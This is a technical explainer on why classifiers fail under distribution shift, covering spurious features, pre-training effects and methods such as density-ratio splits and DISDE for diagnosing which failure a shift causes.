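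Suppose the reliable feature is a measure of the animal's shape, and the spurious feature, the background, is +1 or −1. The least typical majority animals have a shape value of 0.5 in the direction of their label, and the least typical minority animals have a value of 5, because there are few of them. A classifier that uses shape alone needs a weight of 2 to give every animal a score of at least 1, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. Weights of 0.4 for shape and 0.8 for the background also meet this requirement, giving the majority animal 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 1 and the minority animal 0.4 × 5 − 0.8 = 1.2. This weight vector has a length of about 0.89, less than half that of the shape-only solution. But an animal with a shape value of 0.5 against the other background scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier gets it wrong.

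Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, when the spurious feature is +1 or −1, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1, where r = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖

In the example, r is 0.1, so the spurious weight must be at least 0.37. When the minority is as hard to separate as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the upper bound is zero. In these tasks, max-margin classifiers therefore rely on the spurious feature if and only if there is a geometric skew.

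### Statistical skew

Training stops long before it reaches the max-margin solution, which causes a separate problem even in the simplest task, where there is no geometric skew. Let p = 0.9 and the loss on each example be e^(−y·score), which behaves much like the usual logistic loss.

At first all examples have the same loss and affect the weights equally. The first update moves the spurious weight by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for every 1 it adds to the reliable weight. As the spurious weight grows, the loss on minority examples becomes relatively larger, and they increasingly push it back down. The two effects balance when:

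p·e^(−w_sp) = (1 − p)·e^(w_sp), so w_sp = ½ ln(p/(1 − p))

For p = 0.9 this is about 1.10. The reliable weight keeps growing, so the spurious feature's share of the score falls towards zero, but extremely slowly, because the updates shrink along with the loss. If training time is the learning rate (the size of each step) times the number of steps, the spurious weight is still 17% of the reliable one at time 1,000. It falls to 10% at about time 98,000 and to 5% at nearly 6 billion.

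Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect *statistical skew*. They prove that in any of their tasks without a geometric skew, the spurious share of the score shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. In the simplest task, the spurious weight never exceeds the reliable one, so reversing the correlation makes the classifier less certain but causes no errors. Errors appear if the spurious feature is also stronger than in training, or if the reliable feature is sometimes faint.

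To isolate this effect in neural networks, they began with a dataset in which the spurious feature agreed with the label exactly half the time. They then copied the examples where the two agreed until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Copying didn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature, both on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

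### Memorised exceptions

Many researchers had thought that models rely on spurious features partly because they have more parameters than training examples, which lets them memorise exceptions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that models can rely on spurious features even with fewer parameters than examples. They trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input determined the label perfectly. Another agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and the remaining 298 were random noise.

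The model classified every training example correctly, but scored below 40% on test data in which the correlation was reversed. It was still worse than chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model used the large, unreliable input for most examples and the noise for the exceptions. Noise works well for fitting exceptions in high dimensions because a weight vector built from their noise raises their scores in proportion to the number of dimensions, d, while its effect on other examples grows only with √d.

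This matches the results on Waterbirds, where the network fitted almost every rare training example and still failed on new ones. Puli and colleagues prove that if the training examples outnumber the inputs, a classifier that gives every example the same score on the correct side must use only the reliable input. The max-margin criterion is therefore part of the problem, because it allows much larger scores for the majority than for the exceptions.

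### Does the reliable feature catch up?

Spurious features slow the learning of reliable ones, but they don't always prevent it. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested this in *Complexity Matters* with artificial features whose complexity they could adjust. For example, the spurious feature could be whether four bits contain an even number of −1s, and the reliable feature could be whether ten bits do. The simpler the spurious feature and the stronger its correlation with the label, the longer a small network took to learn the reliable feature. With a constant supply of new examples, however, the network eventually learned the reliable feature perfectly, even when the two features agreed 99% of the time.

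Shah and colleagues probably found a more extreme bias because of their data. In the stacked pictures, the digit always matched the label, and in the dataset with an imperfect simple feature, the networks could memorise a fixed set of exceptions. Networks can't memorise the exceptions when training constantly supplies new ones. Qiu and colleagues also found that separate groups of neurons learned the two features, and that the spurious group remained after the networks had learned the reliable feature. When they trained on limited data, the delay lowered accuracy.

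LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, explain the delay with a proof. In their task, the reliable feature is whether two inputs differ, which determines the label, so neither input is informative alone. The spurious feature is a third input that usually equals the label. Early in training, both features grow exponentially in a network with one hidden layer, but the spurious feature starts with a large lead. Once the network uses it to classify the majority of examples confidently, those examples produce almost no further updates, and the reliable feature stops growing. If the exceptions are rare enough, accuracy on them tends to zero as the number of inputs increases, even when there is enough data to learn the reliable feature without the spurious one present.

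The result changes when a fixed share λ of the examples are exceptions. In simulations with enough exceptions, the spurious feature grew, then shrank, and some neurons learned the reliable feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this only for a simplified model of one neuron, where the reliable feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is about 0.40 when one example in ten is an exception and 0.09 when one in a hundred is.

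Several other works show that the data alone do not determine the outcome:

- Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger learning rates made networks rely less on spurious features across many datasets and types of network. They attribute part of the effect to confident mistakes on the exceptions.
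- *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that the choice of activation function, the non-linear step inside each neuron, can alter the simplicity bias.
- *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a linear approximation of a network, that a frequent and strong spurious feature is learned faster early in training.
- *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives a more hopeful result for training on small random batches. In its model, updates computed from the whole dataset favour shortcuts, while random batches favour reliable features.

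The last result seems to conflict with that of LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose network also trained on random batches and learned the shortcut first, but the two analyses cover different periods of training. The game-theoretic model describes which features survive in the long run, and it assumes that the network contains a separate subnetwork for each feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow training over a limited period, which is closer to how developers train models.

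### What the reference data leave open

Poor extrapolation has a different cause. Training changes a model only in response to its errors on the reference data. If those data are daytime photographs, two classifiers that give the same answers on all of them have the same loss, and the data provide no reason to choose the one that also works at night. Which classifier training produces then depends on the initial weights, the network's design and the training method.

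Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, showed experimentally how much the reference data leave undetermined. They took pre-trained image models, including CLIP, and for each one trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the model's internal representation of each reference image. They then trained a final layer on the reference data for both networks and compared the two on shifted data.

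The student matched the pre-trained model's accuracy on the reference distribution, but on shifted versions of ImageNet it gained only about half as much effective robustness over ordinary models as the pre-trained model did. It did worse still on iWildCam and on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. Spurious features probably don't explain the gap, because the student was trained to copy the pre-trained model's descriptions, including any spurious features in them.

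### Feature contamination

Zhang and colleagues also found that training can make extrapolation worse by teaching a network features uncorrelated with the label. They call this *feature contamination*. It happens because a neuron with the common ReLU activation outputs zero and gets no weight updates whenever its input score is negative.

A neuron that has begun to respond to cats can also learn to respond to brightness, even if brightness is unrelated to the animal in the training photographs. Each cat photograph activates the neuron, and the update adds a little of everything in the picture to its weights, including the brightness. A dog photograph would subtract the same brightness, but the neuron is inactive for dogs, so nothing is subtracted. The learned response to brightness does no harm in daylight, but at night the missing brightness lowers the neuron's activation and can switch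 it off, even when the cat's shape is clearly visible.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in a network with one hidden layer, even when the reliable features determine the label perfectly and training includes *weight decay*, a penalty that shrinks the weights. In their model, the background features take values between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 after the shift. The network's loss approaches zero on the reference distribution but not under the shift. If every neuron is linear, the contamination disappears because both classes update the weights and the background contributions cancel.

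The evidence from real networks is less direct. When the researchers added red borders to CIFAR-10 photographs regardless of class, visualisations of the trained network's features changed colour. However, it is hard to be sure that a feature of real images is uncorrelated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, independently of the animal. The accuracy of a network trained on these images fell by at least 20 points when every test image was green. They traced the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

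### The logistic regression theorem

The initial weights are one of the things that can decide a model's behaviour where the data leave it open, and pre-training changes the initial weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked out the consequences for logistic regression, a linear classifier whose score w·x determines the probability of each label. Training minimises:

L_ref(w) = Σ ln(1 + e^(−y·w·x))

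The sum runs over all reference examples. The theorem has two conditions:

- All reference inputs lie in a subspace W_ref with fewer dimensions than the full input space, so at least one direction shows no variation in the data. If every training photograph has a darkness value of zero, for instance, darkness is such a direction.
- The loss has a minimum. This rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because longer weights would then always reduce the loss further.

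Under these conditions, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate converges to:

ŵ = w*_ref + proj_⊥ w_init

Here w*_ref lies in W_ref and depends only on the reference data. The other term is the component of the initial weights orthogonal to W_ref, which training does not change.

The proof first looks at a single update. The gradient of the loss is:

∇L_ref(w) = −Σ y·x / (1 + e^(y·w·x))

This is a sum of multiples of the reference inputs, so every update lies inside W_ref and the part of the weights outside it never changes. That part also doesn't affect the score of any reference input, so it doesn't affect the updates. Training therefore follows the same path inside W_ref as it would if the outside part were zero.

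All paths inside W_ref also end at the same point. Any change to the weights within W_ref changes the score of at least one reference input, and the loss curves upward along every such change. The loss is therefore *strictly convex* in the subspace, so it can have only one minimum there. With a small enough learning rate, no step moves the weights farther from that minimum, and the distance shrinks to zero.

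### A worked example

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the reference data consist of four examples at (1, 0), three positive and one negative. The score at (1, 0) is w₁, so the loss is 3·ln(1 + e^(−w₁)) + ln(1 + e^(w₁)). Setting its derivative to zero gives e^(w₁) = 3, so w₁ = ln 3, or about 1.10. The model then gives a positive label at (1, 0) a probability of 75%, the share of positive examples in the data. Training reaches this value of w₁ from any starting point and leaves w₂ at its initial value.

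| Initial second weight | Learned weights | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (1.10, −2) | 1.10, positive | −0.90, negative |
| 0 | (1.10, 0) | 1.10, positive | 1.10, positive |
| +2 | (1.10, +2) | 1.10, positive | 3.10, positive |

No test on the reference data could tell the three models apart. If inputs at (1, 1) are positive, the model whose pre-training produced a second weight of +2 gives the right answer with confidence, and the model whose pre-training produced −2 gives the wrong one. Pre-training can therefore hurt extrapolation as well as help it.

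To see what happens to a spurious feature, give each photograph three coordinates. The first is +1 if the ears look like a cat's and −1 otherwise, the second is +1 indoors and −1 outdoors, and the third is darkness, which is zero in every training photograph. In 40 training photographs, the ears and the setting agree with the label as follows:

| | Setting agrees | Setting disagrees |
|---|---|---|
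| Ears agree | 27 | 3 |
| Ears disagree | 9 | 1 |

The ears indicate the correct label in 75% of the photographs and the setting does in 90%. The loss is lowest when the ears have a weight of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and the setting has a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. A model that starts with a weight of zero on the setting, because its pre-training data had no such correlation, ends at 2.20, as does a model that starts at 5. Since the setting always outweighs the ears, both models are right 90% of the time on the reference data and 10% of the time if the correlation reverses. Their initial weights can still make them differ on photographs taken at night, because darkness lies outside the subspace.

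### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem limits what pre-training can change, but it doesn't show that pre-training can help with every new kind of input. In a linear model, pre-training has no effect on extrapolation to inputs that are far from all the training data but still inside W_ref. Such inputs can exist because a subspace is usually much larger than the support of the data in it. In the two-coordinate example, the point (−1, 0) is one of these inputs, so every initialisation gives it the same score.

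Real images also don't lie exactly in a smaller subspace, because camera noise adds some variation in every direction. Taken literally, the theorem would then imply that the initial weights have no effect on the trained model, but they can still matter because training is finite. Suppose that two of the three positive examples had second coordinates of +0.01 and −0.01 instead of zero. The loss would then be lowest when the second weight is zero, but with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent would need nearly 300,000 steps to shrink that weight by two-thirds from its initial value. Directions in which the reference data barely vary therefore behave much like directions in which they don't vary at all.

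Early stopping can preserve initial weights inside the subspace too. In the original example, with a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes about 7.5% of the remaining distance to ln 3 once the weight is close. After 10 steps nearly half the distance remains, and after 100 almost none does. So a model that starts with little weight on a spurious feature can keep some of that advantage if training is short, which is one reason to consider light fine-tuning as a remedy.

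The theorem excludes perfectly separable data, which are common in practice because large networks often fit every training example. Nagarajan and colleagues and Puli and colleagues studied only separable tasks, so the theorem doesn't cover their results. If all four examples at (1, 0) were positive, w₁ would grow forever while w₂ stayed fixed. A model that started with weights (0, −2) would at first classify (1, 1) as negative, but with a learning rate of 0.1 it would classify it as positive after about 20 steps. The effect of pre-training on new inputs can therefore fade as training continues.

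Pre-training can also reduce reliance on a spurious feature when the data are separable. In the simplest task of Nagarajan and colleagues, with p = 0.9, a model that starts from zero has a spurious weight equal to 17% of the reliable one at time 1,000. If the model instead starts with a reliable weight of 11 and a spurious weight of zero, its loss is already so small that the weights hardly move, and the ratio at time 1,000 is about 0.1%. Both models would eventually approach the same max-margin solution, but that would take far longer than anyone trains in practice. Pre-training helps in this way only if the model can already do the task using the reliable feature before fine-tuning begins. A model with a new, randomly initialised final layer can't do this, but a working zero-shot classifier might.

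The theorem's formula also fails under common changes to the training method. Weight decay shrinks the part of the weights outside W_ref, so with enough training it would erase everything pre-training contributed there. Optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately, such as Adam, can move the weights out of the subspace.

The largest gap is between linear models and deep networks. In logistic regression the features are fixed and training only sets their weights, whereas full fine-tuning also changes the features. Fine-tuning can therefore alter a network's behaviour on inputs unlike the reference data, including behaviour that was correct after pre-training. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which a few simple features are enough to classify the training set perfectly and the network effectively loses its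 other initial features. Feature contamination is another change to the features that can't occur in a linear model. Zhang and colleagues conjecture, with only preliminary evidence, that pre-training on diverse data reduces contamination by arranging the irrelevant features so that later layers can process them linearly.

Pre-training might also affect how a deep network uses spurious features, in ways that the theorem rules out for a linear one. If a pre-trained network already represents ears and muzzles in a linearly separable form, the setting is no longer the simpler feature. The geometric skew may also shrink if weights with a small norm are enough to separate the majority by anatomy. And a network that has seen many outdoor cats in pre-training may learn more from the few outdoor cats in the reference data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept this last possibility for language models,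 but count it as extrapolation from a few exceptions to others like them.

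## How can one tell which failure a shift causes?

In the linear theory, pre-training can change how a model treats new kinds of input, but not how much weight it gives to a misleading feature of the reference data. A developer whose model loses accuracy therefore needs to know which of the two problems is responsible. The distinction matters for other remedies too. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared 15 specialised training methods with ordinary training, and none did consistently better both on datasets with new kinds of input and on datasets with changed correlations.

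The size of the accuracy loss doesn't reveal its cause. Some methods compare the old and new data, and others divide a particular model's accuracy loss into parts. If these suggest a possible cause, such as the setting of a photograph, a developer can test the model on it directly.

### Splitting the new data by density ratio

Cohen-Wang and colleagues sort each new input as in-support or out-of-support by estimating the *density ratio* p_ref(x)/p_shift(x), where p_ref(x) and p_shift(x) are the input's probabilities under the reference and shifted distributions. The ratio is below 1 for inputs that are more common in the new data than in the old. Ideally, they would set aside the inputs for which p_ref(x) is tiny, but p_ref(x) is very difficult to estimate for images, which consist of many thousands of numbers. Estimating the ratio requires only a classifier that can tell the two datasets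 apart.

The method needs inputs from both distributions but no labels. It has four steps:

1. Mix the two datasets and train a classifier to predict which one each picture came from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined 100,000 ImageNet pictures with each shifted test set and fine-tuned a large CLIP model.
2. Calibrate the classifier, so that about 20% of the pictures to which it gives a 20% probability of coming from ImageNet really do come from there.
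3. Convert each probability to a density ratio.
4. Count a new picture as out-of-support if its ratio is below 0.2.

A classifier can memorise the pictures it trains on, so the researchers divided each shifted test set into ten parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they took the ImageNet pictures from the same 200 classes. Otherwise the classifier could have identified many ImageNet pictures by their class alone.

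The conversion in step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [p(ref | x) / p(shift | x)] × [p(shift) / p(ref)]

The last factor corrects for the sizes of the two datasets. ImageNet Sketch has 50,889 pictures, so the factor is 50,889/100,000, or about 0.51. If the classifier gives a sketch a 20% probability of coming from ImageNet, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) × 0.51 ≈ 0.13, and the sketch is out-of-support. Without the correction, the ratio would be 0.25, and the sketch would count as in-support. A sketch needs a probability of at least 28% to count as in-support. A photograph from ImageNet-V2 needs 67%, because that set has only 10,000 pictures and its factor is therefore 10,000/100,000, or 0.1.

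Calibration can also change the result. Large networks are often overconfident, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues used *temperature scaling*, which multiplies the classifier's raw score by a constant chosen to minimise the loss on a separate set of examples. Suppose a sketch has a raw score of −1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 17% and a ratio of 0.10. A constant of 0.5 raises the score to −0.8, the probability to 31% and the ratio to 0.23, so the sketch is now in-support. To check the calibrated classifiers, the researchers sorted the outputs into 100 bins and found that the predicted and actual proportions were close.

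The choice of 0.2 as the threshold can greatly affect the results. In the cat and dog example, outdoor cats make up 5% of the training photographs and 45% of the new ones, so their density ratio is 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. Indoor dogs have the same ratio. With a threshold of 0.2, a classifier that recognised both the animal and the setting would therefore put 90% of the new photographs out-of-support, although the training set contains many examples of both groups. With a threshold of 0.1, it would put none of them there. The ratio is low because these photographs are very common in the new data. Users of the method can detect such cases by trying several thresholds and checking whether the reference data contain anything similar to the photographs it labels out-of-support.

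The classifier may also rely on differences that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the new cat and dog photographs come from an app that compresses them more heavily. The classifier could identify almost every new picture from traces of the compression, and the ratios would be close to zero even if the animals, settings and lighting were the same as before. A subtle difference like this may explain why the classifier put most of ImageNet-V2 out-of-support. Converting all the images to the same size and format before training the classifier removes some of these clues. Looking at samples from both parts also helps, because if they look alike, the model may not need to extrapolate in any way that affects its accuracy.

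If most of the errors are on in-support inputs, poor extrapolation is not the main problem, but the model doesn't necessarily rely on a spurious feature. The new data may contain more of the difficult cases that also occur in the reference data, such as animals half hidden behind furniture. Recht and colleagues suspected something similar with ImageNet-V2.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

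Ye and colleagues describe a whole shift with two numbers, one for new features and one for changed correlations. Let z be a value of some feature that does not determine the label, such as the setting, and let p(z) and q(z) be its probabilities in the reference and shifted data. *Diversity shift* is computed over S, the set of values that occur in only one of the two:

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

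*Correlation shift* is computed over T, the set of values that occur in both:

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either dataset. The definitions assume that each class is equally common before and after the shift, which reweighting the data can ensure.

If the setting is the only feature in the reversed cat and dog data, the integrals become sums over "indoors" and "outdoors". Both datasets have half their photographs in each setting. Neither setting is new, so the diversity shift is 0. Among indoor photographs, the probability of a cat falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probability of a dog rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the absolute differences add up to 1.6. The total is also 1.6 for outdoor photographs. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8.

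If lighting is the only feature in the move from day to night, daylight has probability 1 in the reference data and 0 in the new data, and night has the opposite. The diversity shift is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. No value occurs in both datasets, so the correlation shift is 0. If only half the new photographs were taken at night, the diversity shift would be 0.25, so it is not the share of new photographs with unseen lighting. Ye and colleagues also warn that neither number measures how difficult a shift is for a model.

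Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real images, so the method has to learn them. It needs labelled examples from both distributions, and works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict which dataset an example came from, using both the picture and its label. The network first reduces the picture to eight numbers, then combines these with the label.
2. Estimate how densely each dataset, and each class within it, fills the space of these eight numbers. This involves placing a small bell curve on every example and adding the curves together.
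3. Draw 10,000 points from the density of the combined data. A point counts towards diversity shift if either dataset has a density below 10⁻¹² there, and towards correlation shift if both have densities above 0.0005.
4. Average the corresponding terms of the formulas over all the points, correcting for how likely each point was to be drawn.

The label is needed in step 1 because the setting alone would not identify the dataset in the reversed example. The setting and the label together do, since an indoor cat probably comes from the reference data and an indoor dog from the new data.

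Ye and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits whose colour, red or green, was linked to their class. With the strength of the link set to 0.1 in the training data and 0.9 in the test data, the method estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 and no diversity shift. If those settings are the share of digits whose colour matches their class, the formula gives a correlation shift of 0.8, as it did for the cats and dogs. The estimated correlation shift fell steadily to zero as they lowered the test setting to 0.1. When they made the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, the method estimated a diversity shift of 0.93 and no correlation shift.

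The method can thus tell the two kinds of shift apart in a clear case, but its estimates are imprecise. With a different type of network, the estimates for the coloured digits ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 after 500 rounds of training and from 0.82 to 0.98 after 4,000. For the tumour images of Camelyon17, the estimated diversity shift averaged 1.07 over five runs, with a standard error of 0.80, although the true value cannot exceed 1.

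It also disagrees sharply with the density-ratio split on two of the ImageNet test sets:

| Test set | Share out-of-support by density ratio | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 81% | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet-R | 98% | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the methods define "new" differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a picture as out-of-support if it is more than five times as likely in the new data as in the old. Ye and colleagues require one of the datasets to have almost no density at that point, after the network has reduced each picture to eight numbers and the bell curves have smoothed the result. Paintings and photographs can easily overlap in such a coarse description.

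Ye and colleagues take the 0.49 as evidence of a substantial correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. But ImageNet-V2 has only ten pictures of each class, very few for estimating a density in eight dimensions, so some of the 0.49 may be noise. The method also assumes that the rule for labelling pictures stays the same, so a change in labelling habits would look like a correlation shift.

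### Dividing a model's loss into parts

A shift between two datasets may do little harm to a particular model. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the model's errors and divide their increase under the shift among possible causes. Their method, DISDE, needs labelled examples from both distributions. It is meant for developers who have enough labelled data from the new distribution to test a model but not enough to train one.

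Let R_ref(x) be the model's average error on input x when labels follow the reference distribution, and R_shift(x) its average error when they follow the shifted one. The two can only be compared for inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore define a *shared distribution* S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

s(x) ∝ p_ref(x)·p_shift(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_shift(x))

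Writing E_S for an average over the shared distribution, and E_ref and E_shift for averages over the original two, they split the increase in error into three terms:

- **Harder familiar inputs:** E_S[R_ref] − E_ref[R_ref]
- **Changed labels:** E_S[R_shift] − E_S[R_ref]
- **Rare or new inputs:** E_shift[R_shift] − E_S[R_shift]

When we add the terms, the averages over S cancel, leaving E_shift[R_shift] − E_ref[R_ref], the total increase.

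There are no samples from the shared distribution, so the method reweights samples from the reference and new datasets. It trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, much like the density-ratio split. If the datasets are the same size, each reference example is weighted by its predicted probability of coming from the new data, and each new example by its predicted probability of coming from the reference data. A reference example with a 50% probability therefore counts 25 times as much as one with a 2% probability. The weighted average error on the reference data estimates E_S[R_ref], and the weighted average error on the new data estimates E_S[R_shift]. If the datasets differ in size, the weights need a correction.

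### The employment example

Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. Most of the loss came from changed labels:

| Term | Percentage points lost | What a large value would recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar inputs | 0.78 | Reweight the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland's population |
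| Changed labels | 6.29 | Look for a missing feature, or collect labelled data in Maryland |
| Rare or new inputs | 1.35 | Survey the kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia |

The researchers had created this shift by leaving education out of the data. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it, so a person in Maryland and a person in West Virginia who look the same in the remaining data have different chances of having a job. A new model trained on West Virginia data that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

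This success shows that the method can detect a cause the researchers already knew about, but the decomposition itself doesn't identify the missing feature. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) proposes a method that gives more detail about the features an analyst does have, by looking for the smallest set whose relationship to the label must be updated to recover the lost performance.

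In another experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or younger and tested it on the general population. Rare or new inputs accounted for 17.21 points of the drop in performance, and the other terms were close to zero. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%.

They then repeated the experiment with a training set that overrepresented young people but also included older people. Rare or new inputs now accounted for 5.15 points, harder familiar inputs for 2.03, and changed labels for 0.27. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, so a large value for rare or new inputs doesn't prove that a developer must collect new data. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the split between rare or new inputs and harder familiar ones can be somewhat arbitrary.

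### Why the choice of features changes the answer

The same shift can count as a change in inputs or a change in labels, depending on how the analyst describes the inputs. For example, the indoor-means-cat classifier's error rises from 10% to 90% when the pattern reverses. If we describe each photograph only by its setting, each setting is as common as before, but its labels have changed. If we describe each photograph by both setting and animal, the labels stay the same, because an outdoor cat is a cat in both datasets, and only the proportions of the four groups have changed. Under this second description, the shared distribution gives each group a weight of 25%, and the classifier's error on that distribution is 50%.

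| Description of the photograph | Harder familiar inputs | Changed labels | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting only | 0 points | 80 points | 0 points |
| Setting and animal | 40 points | 0 points | 40 points |

Both rows are correct, and both describe a model that fails entirely because of a spurious feature. The failure shows up in the label term only if the description includes just the feature the model relies on. With a full description, it is counted under changes in inputs, including 40 points for "rare or new inputs", even though those inputs are not new.

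Cai and colleagues found a similar contrast in a version of WILDS-FMoW, using each network's own features to describe the satellite images. They compared an ordinary network with one trained by DANN, a method that pushes the network to learn features that look the same in the reference and shifted data.

| Training method | Harder familiar inputs | Changed labels | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
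| Ordinary | 2.82 points | −0.04 points | 4.62 points |
| DANN | 0.25 points | 5.29 points | 1.49 points |

Both networks lost about 7 points in total. DANN made the inputs look more alike, as intended, but inputs with similar features then had different labels in the two datasets. A developer might conclude that the labels were stable after seeing only the ordinary network's results, or the opposite after seeing only DANN's.

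DISDE also stops working when the two distributions have no inputs in common. If every training photograph shows daylight and every new one shows night, and the description includes the lighting, there is no shared distribution on which to compare the labels. The density-ratio split still works here because it classifies all the new photographs as out-of-support.

### Attribution to several causes

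Real data often change in more than two ways at once. A hospital may get older patients, measure their vital signs differently and treat them differently. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) divide a model's loss among such changes using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. Each variable has a *mechanism*, meaning its distribution given its direct causes, and any mechanism can change independently of the rest.

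The method reweights the reference data to estimate how the model would perform if only some of the mechanisms had changed. It then assigns each mechanism a *Shapley value*, the average performance drop its change adds over every order in which the changes could occur. Suppose a change in inputs alone would lower performance by 4 points, a change in how labels depend on inputs would lower it by 2, and both together would lower it by 10. The input change adds 4 points to the drop if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is 6. The other change adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 4. The shares always add up to the total drop.

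Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from the Midwestern United States, leaving out some of the older ones, and applied it in the South, using records from only 250 patients. The method attributed 29.5% of the loss in performance to the change in age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the overall loss by 36.6%, which was better than retraining on the Southern patients or on both datasets combined.

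On Camelyon17, they attributed most of the loss to changes in the images and little to changes in how labels depend on them. This doesn't rule out spurious features. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) points out that a network may rely on artefacts of how a hospital stains its slides or collects its samples, which may be misleading at another hospital. So when a new staining style changes the images, the harm may still come from a shortcut the network learned at the old hospitals.

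The method requires a known causal graph with every variable observed, and the mechanisms must not produce values in the new data that were impossible in the old. The last condition excludes the clearest cases of extrapolation. An error in the graph can also cause the method to attribute the loss to too many mechanisms. In one simulation, only the dependence of the label on the input had changed, but when the researchers gave the method a graph with that arrow reversed, it attributed part of the loss to each of two mechanisms. Data alone generally can't determine the arrow's direction, so someone has to know how the data were generated.

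### Comparing accuracy across groups

Once a developer suspects a particular feature, the simplest test is to measure accuracy separately for each combination of label and feature. The pattern across the groups is more informative than the lowest accuracy. The table shows invented accuracies for three models that do badly on outdoor cats for different reasons.

| Group | Model relies on the setting | Outdoor photographs are harder | Cats were rare in training |
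|---|---|---|---|
| Cats indoors | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Cats outdoors | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Dogs indoors | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Dogs outdoors | 95% | 75% | 95% |

A model that relies on the setting does worse on cats outdoors but better on dogs outdoors. If outdoor photographs are harder to classify, accuracy falls outdoors for both animals. If the problem is a skewed class frequency, the model does worse on cats both indoors and outdoors.

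The test needs labels for both the class and the suspected feature, and enough examples in the smallest group. If a model classifies 60% of 25 outdoor cats correctly, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so a moderate gap could be due to chance. Small groups are common for the features that cause trouble. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that 24% of the women in CelebA are blond, but only 2% of the men.

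Accuracy estimates from unlabelled data are hard to substitute for collecting labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels, and found that they fail when the subpopulations involve a strong spurious correlation. They did not fail this way when the subpopulations were ordinary object categories, which suggests that the spurious correlation was responsible.

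It may be easier to do without labels for the suspected feature. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for exceptions to a shortcut by slightly altering each training input after training. A network can classify most examples with one shared rule but has to fit the exceptions individually, so small alterations change its predictions for the exceptions far more often. When Kumar used these examples to rebalance the Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. It reached 85.8% with the true group labels, so the method seems to have found many of the right examples. Like OODSelect, the method produces a set of suspicious examples, and someone still has to work out what they have in common.

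### Editing the suspected feature

Low accuracy on outdoor cats doesn't show that the setting causes the errors, because outdoor cats might also be farther from the camera or in unusual poses. An editing test changes only the suspected feature and checks whether the prediction changes. Shah and colleagues ran a simple version of this test by shuffling the digits and vehicles in their stacked pictures.

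For the cats and dogs, we could replace the living room behind each cat with a lawn. The edit itself may cause errors, since a cut-out cat with unnatural edges is a new kind of picture. We therefore need a control that replaces one room with another. Suppose the model's prediction changes to "dog" for 300 of 1,000 cats when we add the lawn, and for 40 when we add a different room. The difference of 260 is a reasonable estimate of how many predictions depend on the indoor setting.

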